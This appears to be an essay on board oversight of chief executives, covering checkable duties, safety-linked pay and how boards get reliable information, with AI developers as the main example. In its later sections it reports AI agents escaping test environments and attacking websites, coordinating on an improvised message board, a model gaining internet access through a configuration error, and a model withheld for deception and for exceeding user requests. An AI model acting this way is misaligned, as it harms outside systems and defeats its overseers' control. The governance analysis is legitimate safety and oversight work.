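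Conduct means how the chief executive behaves while pursuing those results, including whether they are candid with the board and how they treat other executives. Chief executives have more control over their conduct than over almost any result. The Saylor Academy textbook suggests that directors rate how often the chief executive shows a desired behaviour and what effect it has. That works for behaviour directors can see, but most of what Mira Murati described when she complained that Altman undermined her and set executives against each other happened outside the boardroom. At Microsoft, the independent directors also consider what senior executives say about Nadella's leadership.

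A reserved matter is a decision the chief executive may not take without the board's approval. Typical examples are the annual budget, large acquisitions, borrowing above a set amount, and deals with companies in which the chief executive has a stake. British companies often keep a formal schedule of these decisions, while American ones tend to put the limits in a policy on delegated authority. The limits need precise wording. For instance, a rule requiring approval for contracts above $50 million should count linked contracts together, so that a manager can't avoid approval by splitting one deal into three.

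A requirement to inform the board is much weaker than a requirement to get its approval. Advance notice of ChatGPT would have let OpenAI's directors ask questions about the launch, but they could have blocked it directly only if public releases had been a reserved matter, meaning a decision that needs board approval. But a board that reserves too many decisions slows the company down.

These differences should affect the scoring. Extra revenue can reasonably make up for a missed hiring target, but it should not make up for misleading the directors or signing a deal without their required approval. If the board combines everything into one weighted average, extra revenue can offset those failures too.

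### Making an expectation checkable

Larcker and colleagues criticise "adjective-based" scorecards, such as one that included whether a candidate "is confident and decisive". They prefer lists of outcomes, such as raising revenue to $800 million by a given year or matching the customer-satisfaction ratings of leading American competitors. But their model list also includes making manufacturing "a strength of the company", which two directors could judge quite differently.

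"Communicate openly" has the same fault. It doesn't specify what the chief executive must communicate, to whom or how soon. Someone who answers every question honestly and volunteers nothing could claim to have met it. A board could rewrite this and two other common phrases as follows:

| Vague wording | Checkable wording | How the board checks |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate openly with the board. | Tell every director in writing at least seven days before any product becomes available to the public, whatever its expected size. If something you told the board turns out to be wrong, correct it in writing within two working days of finding out. | Compare the dates of notices with launch dates, and the dates of corrections with the dates when errors came to light. |
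| Treat executives fairly. | When two executives share a decision, give both the same written account of who has the final say. Do not penalise anyone for speaking to a director. | An independent director interviews each senior executive in confidence twice a year. |
| Avoid conflicts of interest. | List every stake you hold in a company that does business with us or is negotiating to. Update the list within ten days of any change, and take no part in decisions about those companies. | Compare the list with the company's contracts and the minutes of the relevant decisions. |

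The words "whatever its expected size" matter because, if Altman's duty had covered only "major launches", he could have decided in good faith that the low-key release of ChatGPT wasn't one. Wherever possible, a duty should be triggered by an event that anyone can recognise, so that the chief executive doesn't decide whether the rule applies.

The drawback of precise wording is that people tend to treat a list as complete. A chief executive might disclose everything on it and nothing else, or mention an awkward fact on page 90 of a briefing. So the board should also keep a general duty, perhaps to tell directors anything they would reasonably want to know before making a decision. This covers what the drafters didn't foresee, and the specific duties still make the most likely breaches easy to prove. To detect a false statement, the board also needs another source of information to compare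 it with.

### What the listing rules require and what boards do

The NYSE rule on compensation committees requires independent directors to evaluate the chief executive against approved goals and set the chief executive's pay based on that evaluation. A separate committee of independent directors must oversee the evaluation of management in general. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the exchange's governance rules in November 2003 (NYSE, 2003).

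The rule leaves the content of the goals almost entirely to the company. It covers only goals "relevant to CEO compensation", so a board can comply without writing anything about candour. For long-term incentives, the official commentary advises committees to consider the company's performance, shareholder returns compared with other companies, what similar chief executives receive, and past awards, but it doesn't mention conduct. A company that has just gone public needs only one independent member on the committee at first, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

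Nasdaq, where Microsoft's shares trade, requires independent directors to decide or recommend the chief executive's pay without the chief executive in the room. It doesn't require an evaluation against approved goals, although Microsoft carries one out. Private companies aren't subject to exchange rules.

That may help explain why the 2013 Survey on CEO Performance Evaluations found that ten per cent of the companies surveyed had never evaluated their chief executive (summarised in Pandes, 2013). Two Stanford research centres and The Miles Group, a consulting firm, questioned more than 160 chief executives and directors of public and private companies in North America. In Spencer Stuart's survey six years earlier, every director had reported that the chief executive was evaluated at least once a year.

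Directors also rated the process more highly than chief executives did, with 83% calling it effective compared with 63%. Yet nearly half of the chief executives disagreed with nothing in their own evaluation, and only 12% thought their overall rating was too high or too low. David Larcker, one of the Stanford researchers, doubted that boards were pressing very hard if chief executives agreed with them so readily. If the agreement came from good evaluations instead, more chief executives would presumably have called the process effective.

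Financial measures dominated the evaluations. Developing talent and planning succession together received about 5% of the weight, and employee satisfaction and turnover 2.5%. Fewer than 5% of evaluations used workplace safety. But every director surveyed said that a lack of transparency with the board would lower a chief executive's rating, and relations with the board tied with mentoring as the most common weakness. The survey is thirteen years old and fairly small, so its percentages may not describe boards today. Still, these directors agreed on a standard of conduct and often thought their own chief executive dealt poorly with the board, which is a good reason to write the standard down.

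### Whether specific goals work

In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of research covering more than 100 tasks and 40,000 people. People consistently performed better when given specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. In one field study from the 1970s, drivers had been loading logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. After researchers gave them a goal of 94%, loads eventually rose to around 90%.

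The effect of goals on performance depends on people accepting the goal, being able to reach it and getting feedback on their progress, and it is weaker for complex tasks. An easy goal doesn't improve performance just because it is specific. But when people control the outcome, specific goals make their performance less variable, because they remove doubt about what is wanted. This finding is probably the most useful one for conduct, because a board needs its chief executive to be consistently rather than exceptionally candid, reporting the same kinds of events every time.

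The main objection is that people pursue what they are measured on and neglect the rest. Steven Kerr gave the classic account in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), with examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Lisa Ordóñez and three co-authors, argues that goals can also encourage cheating and excessive risk. One of its examples is Sears, which set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff then overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. In an experiment by Ordóñez and two colleagues, people made words out of jumbled letters and reported their own scores. Those with a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores, particularly if they had narrowly missed the goal.

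Locke and Latham replied the same year that the critics had relied too heavily on anecdotes and had blamed goal setting for failures caused by badly chosen goals and weak controls. Locke and Latham's earlier work had described many of these dangers and how to manage them.

The reply is persuasive about truck loads, where one number measures most of what the employer wants. It is less convincing for chief executives, because some of the most important parts of their job are the hardest to measure, and large bonuses usually depend on the easily measured parts. Most of the experiments also involved much simpler work. They support telling a chief executive exactly what the board wants, but are much weaker evidence for tying a large bonus to a formula.

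### Microsoft's security-linked pay

Microsoft added security as a separate, non-financial category in its top executives' annual cash bonuses for the financial year that began in July 2024. That April, a US government review board had called the company's security culture inadequate, after hackers linked to China broke into officials' email accounts. To make room for the new category, Microsoft merged the one for products and strategy with the one for customers and stakeholders.

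Financial results determined 70% of Nadella's bonus. Security, culture, and a combined category for products, customers and stakeholders determined 10% each. The maximum score in each of these three non-financial categories was 200%. For the other top executives, the three categories together determined half the bonus.

Anyone can check the financial score. Microsoft set a target of $122.75 billion for operating income and a maximum of $138.70 billion. Actual operating income was $128.84 billion, about 38% of the way from the target to the maximum, so the score was 138%.

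Nobody outside the board can do the same for security, where Nadella scored 140%. Microsoft lists indicators such as reducing cybersecurity risk and building a "security mindset culture". It then lists achievements, including devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its security programme, launching a scheme to share intelligence with European governments and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. It refers to "quantifiable progress" on all six parts of the programme without quantifying it. Microsoft may have good reasons not to publish detailed security targets, and the directors may have had private targets. But most of the published achievements describe effort and activity. They don't show whether Microsoft's systems became harder to break into, or what would have earned a score of 100%.

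Security made up a small part of Nadella's pay. His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million. Security accounted for $750,000 of that target, and he received about $1.05 million for it. His total pay that year was $96.5 million, according to Windows Central, most of it in shares. None of the measures for the share award concerned security, but growth in revenue from Xbox games and services had a weight of 15%. Since shares made up 83% of his target pay, the Xbox measure was worth roughly ten times as much to him as security.

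The new category's effect is unclear. Microsoft started its security programme in November 2023, before it introduced the pay link, so the link can't explain why the programme began. The year before the new scheme, Nadella asked the directors to reduce his bonus because of the security failures, and they used their own judgement to cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. Under the new formula, a score of zero for security would have cost him about a fifth as much as that cut.

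His pay did fall the following year, by about 6% to $90.6 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026), which linked the drop to weaker Xbox revenue. Xbox was the only part of the business to miss its targets, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*.

Microsoft's directors praised Nadella for making clear that security was "non-negotiable", but their bonus formula treated it as one item among several. If he had scored zero on security and the same on everything else, his bonus would still have been 113% of target, down from 127%. Microsoft can recover pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but poor security may involve neither. Directors who regard a standard as non-negotiable could make any bonus conditional on meeting it.

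## Turning a safety mandate into duties a chief executive can be judged on

A bonus that depends on safety only works if the board can tell whether the chief executive met the condition. A year without a disaster is very poor evidence of that, because the worst accidents are rare even at careless companies.

### Why a clean record shows so little

Suppose one AI company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a more careful rival has a 0.2% chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 98% chance of getting through any single year without a disaster, compared with 99.8% for its rival. If the risks stay the same for ten years, the chances of getting through all ten without a disaster are about 82% and 98%.

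Suppose a director doesn't know which kind of company they are supervising and thinks the two equally likely. After one clean year, the probability that it is the careless kind falls from 50% to 49.5%. After ten clean years it is still about 45%, and it would take roughly 120 to bring it down to 10%. A disaster would raise the probability to 91%, leaving a one in eleven chance that the chief executive had been careful but unlucky, and by then the harm would already have been done.

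Annual accounts also make carelessness look profitable. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the careless company saves $500 million a year by testing less. The extra expected damage is 1.8% of $100 billion, or $1.8 billion a year, more than three times the saving. But in 98 years out of 100, only the saving appears in the accounts, and a chief executive who stays for five years has a 90% chance of leaving before a disaster happens.

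Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for real AI companies. When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described the numbers as subjective beliefs, and they don't refer to OpenAI alone. But even a director this worried thinks there is a 96% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe over the next year, however the chief executive behaves.

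### Judging process and early signs

Directors can learn much faster from what a company does before anything goes wrong. They can check whether each required test took place, and do so again with every new model.

Small failures also help a board tell the two companies apart. Suppose that for every disaster there are 100 lesser incidents, such as a model getting out of its test environment. The careless company would then average two a year and the careful one would average one every five years. The chance of going three years without an incident would be about 1 in 400 for the careless company and better than even for the careful one. Three years of records on small failures can therefore distinguish the two companies, even though a century of records on disasters might not.

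This assumes that small failures have the same causes as large ones, which may not be true. It also assumes that both companies notice them equally often. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told the state it lost control of its AI agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A rival with no recorded escapes might just have worse monitoring. A board that marks a chief executive down for each incident gives them a reason not to look for failures. It is better to judge them on who found the failure, how quickly the directors heard about it and whether the same fault came back.

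The weakness of process measures is that people can turn them into box-ticking. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests this can happen without bad faith. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. A chief executive judged on an expectation to "monitor high-risk training" might have received full marks despite that gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed, so the company paused access and developed new tests.

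So the board also needs evidence that the process works. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to break out of their isolated environments. Directors could ask how many attempts succeeded and how long each fault took to fix. They could also ask what the release reviews change. If twenty reviews have not led to a single delay, new safeguard or narrower release, the reviewers may not feel free to object.

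These checks are imperfect. OpenAI wants to build safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A chief executive can follow a good process and still preside over a disaster. Directors can blame a chief executive for not running the available tests, but hardly for missing a danger that none of those tests would have caught.

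### Following the framework and waiting for reviews

The most basic duty is to follow the company's safety framework, its published policy on which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before further training or release. Parts of such frameworks are specific enough to check. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, the company does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. It must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. A board can ask for this record for every model and check that it was written before the decision. Directors will find it harder to assess whether the risk was acceptable, because the framework relies on "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

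A board can't properly judge a chief executive against a safety framework that the chief executive can rewrite during the year. OpenAI presents material changes to the board's safety committee "for oversight" and publishes them with reasons within 30 days, but presenting a change is not asking for approval. In August 2026 the company was rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Although the old text was probably out of date, decisions to lower a threshold or drop a test should be reserved for the board, while the chief executive should be free to make the rules stricter.

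The second duty is to release nothing before its required review is complete. David Schizer set out this standard at the Musk trial and allowed no exception for a model that turned out to be safe. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes him as saying that "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen" and that "what matters is the process issue".

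The arithmetic supports Schizer, because directors should expect a safe outcome most of the time even from the careless company, so a safe outcome can't excuse a skipped review. He also testified that failing to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable, The Mendocino Voice reported. Since he was speaking about assumed facts, his testimony offers boards a useful standard but doesn't show that Altman broke it.

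The duty needs to define "release" more broadly than giving customers access, which is what most people would take it to mean. A model can do damage while only researchers are using it. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to outside users. The duty should cover both steps and early access for selected customers.

A completed review is of little use if the chief executive can ignore it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. A stricter board would require leadership to get its approval before rejecting a recommendation, so that the committee hears about the disagreement before the release.

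### Reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

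A chief executive has to meet these deadlines, but they are not enough for a board, because California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Directors would want to know if an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, but the incident may fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt.

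Under its framework, OpenAI first investigates an incident and then works out whether it has to report it. That order suits a report to a regulator, which should be accurate, but the deadline for notifying directors should run from the first serious alert. If staff detect a problem on Monday morning, every director could have a short, provisional notice by Tuesday morning, two days before a 72-hour deadline expires. The notice can turn out to be wrong, and the board should not mark the chief executive down if it does.

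California is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has ruled on these allegations. A board that received every incident notice within a day could at least compare its own list with the one the company gave the state.

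OpenAI has since said that employees can flag incidents for possible publication and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. That is an improvement, but the group consists of company leaders, who may be embarrassed by the incident. The board should see any case where safety staff wanted to publish and management refused.

### Resources, conflicts of interest and complaints

A chief executive can follow every written rule and still give too few resources to the people who apply the rules. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of very advanced AI 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to that. The promise didn't set yearly amounts, so nobody could say on what date OpenAI had broken it.

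Promised work can lose its staff in the same way. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that the company told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. Managers offered the team other jobs, but she saw no opening to continue the same work and left. A company may have good reasons to reorganise a team, but if it had promised the team's work, the change should require the board's approval.

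The duty should therefore set quarterly minimums for both computing power and filled posts. These must cover safeguards as well as research. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, a large increase that is an obvious target for cuts. Managers could also meet the staffing minimum by relabelling ordinary engineers as safety staff, so someone outside the chief executive's office should check what those staff do.

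Conflicts of interest matter for safety mainly when someone gains from an early release. The chief executive should disclose stakes in suppliers and customers, as at any company. But the board itself creates a similar conflict when it offers a launch bonus. No one who decides whether a model is ready should have any pay tied to its launch date.

The last duty is to protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors can learn more by following what happens to each person who complained, including promotions, pay and departures over the next year, than by counting complaints. The count is a bad measure because it may fall either when conditions improve or when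 people are frightened.

### How the duties apply to decisions made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time in 2026 for the sake of safety. Each decision looks somewhat different when judged against specific duties.

OpenAI's first large pause followed an incident in July, when, according to California's complaint, its agents escaped from testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The chief executive deserves credit for this sacrifice. But OpenAI had concluded on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and its framework already required safeguards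 during development for a model at that level. Part of the slowdown was therefore compliance with a rule, and the board would still have to judge separately why the agents had been able to escape.

OpenAI set itself an easily checked standard that month. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from the monitoring system is false. In September the company's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A fair scorecard would record that the monitoring worked, that the network controls failed only weeks after OpenAI strengthened them, and how many minutes passed between the alert and the halt.

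On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Of the three, this is the best evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a valuable product. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so directors should ask whether it passed the same tests at the same thresholds, and what had changed in less than two months.

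Anthropic delayed work on its next model before an incident occurred. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The decision is more impressive because Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and new shareholders rarely welcome delays.

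In August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later it decided that its next model needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). These positions are compatible because the later one concerned a more powerful model, but a board should give much more weight to the delay than to the earlier reassurance.

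The board would also want the new standard in writing. Otherwise, nobody can tell in January whether Anthropic met the standard or just stopped waiting. Anthropic's experimental plan to wait 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier" for research into more capable ones also needs a written standard. The waiting period is easy to check, but someone has to decide which models it covers. The board should approve any reduction in a standard, because a chief executive who can raise one without approval can usually lower it too.

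### Safety-linked pay at Boeing and Transocean

Older hazardous industries have tied executives' pay to safety for years, with mixed results. In January 2024, five years after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. In March, Boeing told staff that safety and quality would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division. Previously, 75% of the score had depended on financial results and the rest on operational goals that included safety and quality. Boeing also made safety and quality training a condition of receiving any bonus.

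A weight of 60% is much more serious than the 10% Microsoft gave to security. But good results elsewhere can still make up for some bad ones on safety, and sitting through a course is enough to meet the training condition. Boeing has an advantage over AI companies because it can count defects on each aircraft and compare them with decades of records.

The offshore drilling company Transocean shows the danger of judging safety by the wrong measures. In April 2010 an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement the following year, the company called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our company's history", and part of its executives' bonuses reflected that assessment. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

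Transocean based the claim on its rate of recordable injuries and their potential severity. Such rates mostly reflect common accidents like falls, which have little to do with whether a well will blow out. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewarding its chief executive for fewer offensive chatbot replies while its agents were escaping their test environments.

### A scorecard for an invented company

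The scorecard below is for an imaginary developer, Northmere AI, a public benefit corporation with $3 billion in annual revenue. The thresholds are examples, not research findings.

| Expectation | Measure | Threshold | Reserved matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework | A dated record for each model of the remaining risks and why they are acceptable | A record for every model, completed before the decision it supports | Lowering a threshold, dropping a test or rejecting the safety advisers' recommendation |
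| Finish reviews before use | Review dates compared with the dates of first staff and customer access | No access before the review is complete | Any exception, including early access for selected customers |
| Report incidents | Time from first serious alert to notice | Every director within 24 hours; regulators within the legal deadline | Refusing to publish an incident that safety staff want to disclose |
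| Keep promised safety resources | Computing power used and posts filled, by quarter | At least 15% of research computing power and 90% of promised posts | Going below either minimum or closing a safety team |
| Disclose conflicts of interest | Declared interests compared with contracts and pay plans | Updates within ten days; no launch bonus for anyone who approves releases | Deals with any company in which the chief executive has a stake |
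| Protect people who raise concerns | An independent director's check on each complaint and on the complainant's treatment for a year | A reply within 30 days; no retaliation | Dismissing the head of safety or anyone with an open complaint |

Northmere weights only its commercial goals, such as revenue, when it calculates the chief executive's bonus. The six expectations are thresholds that the chief executive must meet to earn the bonus. If every breach cancelled it, a chief executive who sent a notice two hours late would be tempted to backdate the notice. Northmere therefore cancels the whole bonus for knowingly breaking a duty or concealing a breach, but deducts at most a quarter for an accidental breach that the chief executive reports promptly.

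The board also tracks some early warning signs that it doesn't use to set pay, such as how often test attacks get through the company's defences and how many faults recur. Leaving these measures out of bonus calculations gives managers less reason to manipulate them.

### When commercial goals conflict with the duties

The most common conflict is over launch dates. Suppose Northmere plans to release a model on 1 September, but the review won't finish until six weeks later. If the model would bring in $60 million a week, the delay would cost $360 million, or 12% of annual revenue. Unless the board lowers the revenue target, the chief executive would lose part of the bonus for doing what the board asked.

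Northmere therefore reduces the revenue target by the amount lost during the delay. The reviewers certify how many days the review required, since a chief executive might otherwise blame the safety review for a product that would have been late anyway.

Other goals conflict with particular duties. Cutting costs puts pressure on monitoring and safety research, because both need computing power that the company could sell or use for training. Raising money gives managers a reason to delay bad news about an incident. Large customers may refuse to sign a contract without early access. In each case, the chief executive pursues the commercial goal only as far as the duty allows. A chief executive who thinks this is a mistake in a particular case can send the board a written request for an exception, but must do so beforehand and follow the duty until the directors agree.

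This does not conflict with Northmere's legal duty to balance profit against its public purpose. The directors weigh the two when they approve the scorecard, when they have time to think and no launch is imminent, and they can do so again if circumstances change. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, so they could not grant an exception for the sake of revenue.

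The hardest requests will present a commercial goal as a safety goal. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and it wants developers to adopt common thresholds. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company has more power to pull the rest of the industry towards good practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A chief executive could sincerely say that skipping a six-week review would make the world safer by keeping a more responsible company in front.

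That argument is sometimes right, but a chief executive could make it about almost any release, and it serves their own financial interest. Under Northmere's rule, only the board can accept it, after hearing from the safety advisers without the chief executive in the room. If the directors accept it, they record the rival they are worried about, the evidence that a delay would help that rival, and the date when they will check whether they were right.

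## How a board gets reliable information about its chief executive

The duties on a scorecard are of little use unless the directors find out when the chief executive breaks one. But at most companies the chief executive shapes the board's agenda, approves the papers directors receive and chooses which managers present them.

Directors can miss something important without anyone lying. A chief executive who picks ten topics for a three-hour meeting leaves out dozens of others, some of which might have changed a director's mind. Directors can't tell from the meeting alone whether an omission was deliberate. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that Sam Altman told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that in 2023 he "was not trying to deceive the board". Directors need a second source to test a statement like that.

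### Why a strict board may hear less

Directors who supervise more strictly may get less information. The economists Adams and Ferreira (2005) modeled this problem mathematically in a paper later published as *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive.

The model assumes that the chief executive knows things the directors don't, and that directors who learn them give better advice. It also assumes that the chief executive wants some things stockholders don't, such as a bigger company or a favourite project, and so dislikes being overruled. Directors monitor more closely when they are informed, and independent directors are tougher monitors than friendly ones.

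So a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but runs a greater risk of losing control of the decision. In a simplified version, let A be the value of the advice to the chief executive and L the loss if the board overrules them. Let p₀ be the chance that an uninformed board overrules the chief executive, and p₁ the chance that an informed one does. The chief executive shares the information if

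A > (p₁ − p₀) × L.

Suppose a chief executive values the board's advice at 10 and keeping control at 40. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the chance of being overruled from 5% to 20%, an expected loss of 6, so the chief executive shares it. With a strict board, sharing raises the chance from 10% to 50%, an expected loss of 16, so the chief executive keeps quiet. Without the information, the strict board overrules the chief executive only 10% of the time, half as often as the friendly board, and gives worse advice. Stockholders do best with the strictest board that the chief executive will still share information with.

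Pay can also affect a chief executive's willingness to share information with the board. Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, found in a later model that shareholding and private benefits have opposite effects on that willingness. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes another model, in which stockholders who want the board and chief executive to talk typically choose a friendly board and grant the chief executive a lot of equity. In the model, they do this to get better information, though critics usually take the combination as a sign that managers are enriching themselves.

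Neither remedy works well for safety. Shares give a chief executive a stake in the company's value, but not in the harm an AI disaster does to outsiders. A friendly board might hear about more failed tests, but it would be less willing to stop a release. Directors who know little about AI can offer little useful advice in return for bad news, but they can still delay a launch. In the inequality, A is small and L is large, so a chief executive may have less reason to be open about safety than about any other subject.

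A board can change this calculation if it has other sources of information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the strict board will learn the facts anyway, and that it punishes concealment with a penalty of 30. The chief executive then expects to lose 15 by staying silent but only 6 by speaking up, after allowing for the board's advice, so speaking up is the better choice. Other sources can therefore make the chief executive's own reports more honest, even in years when those sources reveal nothing new. This only works if the board punishes concealment much more heavily than bad news.

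The numbers are invented, and the simplified model leaves out conscience and legal duty, which lead many chief executives to share bad news regardless.

### The channels and their weaknesses

Regular reports from managers cover more of the company than any other channel. Managers can be selective, and even honest ones can't report what they haven't noticed or understood. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, compiled a timeline of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, using the company's disclosures and press reports. On 12 May, OpenAI's agents began communicating on an improvised message board. A team noticed this that month but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on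 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. The company took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

A sincere report to the board at the end of June might have mentioned none of this. Directors can reduce the problem by setting the report's format themselves. If every report includes raw counts of alerts, crashes and overdue reviews, directors can see an unusual number before managers have decided whether it matters.

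Executive sessions let directors compare impressions without the chief executive in the room. One director may have heard about a resignation and another about a delayed test, and the two facts together may suggest a problem that neither would alone. But the session itself adds no new facts, so if everything the directors know came from the chief executive, they will only be discussing the chief executive's version. A board learns more if it invites a senior manager to join for half an hour. It should do this at every meeting, so that an invitation doesn't look like an accusation.

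The heads of safety, finance and legal are the most useful people to invite to speak to the board. The head of safety knows which tests a model failed and who wanted to release it anyway. The head of finance can see whether the safety team received the computing power that management promised, and the head of legal knows which incidents the company reported to regulators. All three usually owe their jobs and pay to the chief executive, which gives them good reason to soften what they tell the board. Their own ambitions or grudges may also bias their accounts.

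US Federal Reserve rules require the chief risk officer of a large bank to report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so the board doesn't depend entirely on the chief executive for information about risk. An AI company could have its head of safety report the same way and give a board committee the final say on that person's appointment, pay and dismissal.

Directors should also talk to anyone who leaves the job. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The following month, there was a public dispute over whether the company still had its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI said it remained. A director who spoke to that team every month would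 have known which account was right.

A hotline, like the one OpenAI set up after the WilmerHale review, can give directors information from people they would never meet. Anonymity protects the caller but makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, and in a team of ten, a detailed complaint may identify its author anyway. Someone also has to separate serious reports from ordinary grievances, and if that person works for the chief executive, the most important reports may never reach the board.

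Hotlines also depend on employees believing it is safe to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publish the details.

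Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. In Forlini's (2026) report on the dispute, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They deny leaking information about a new model to the press. They say Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives and believed he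 had their support.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the three have a stake in their own case. Whichever side is right, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe, and will probably have fewer of them, including with directors. The committee could protect its sources by reviewing the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who works on safety, and by making sure that the remaining staff learn which rule the person broke.

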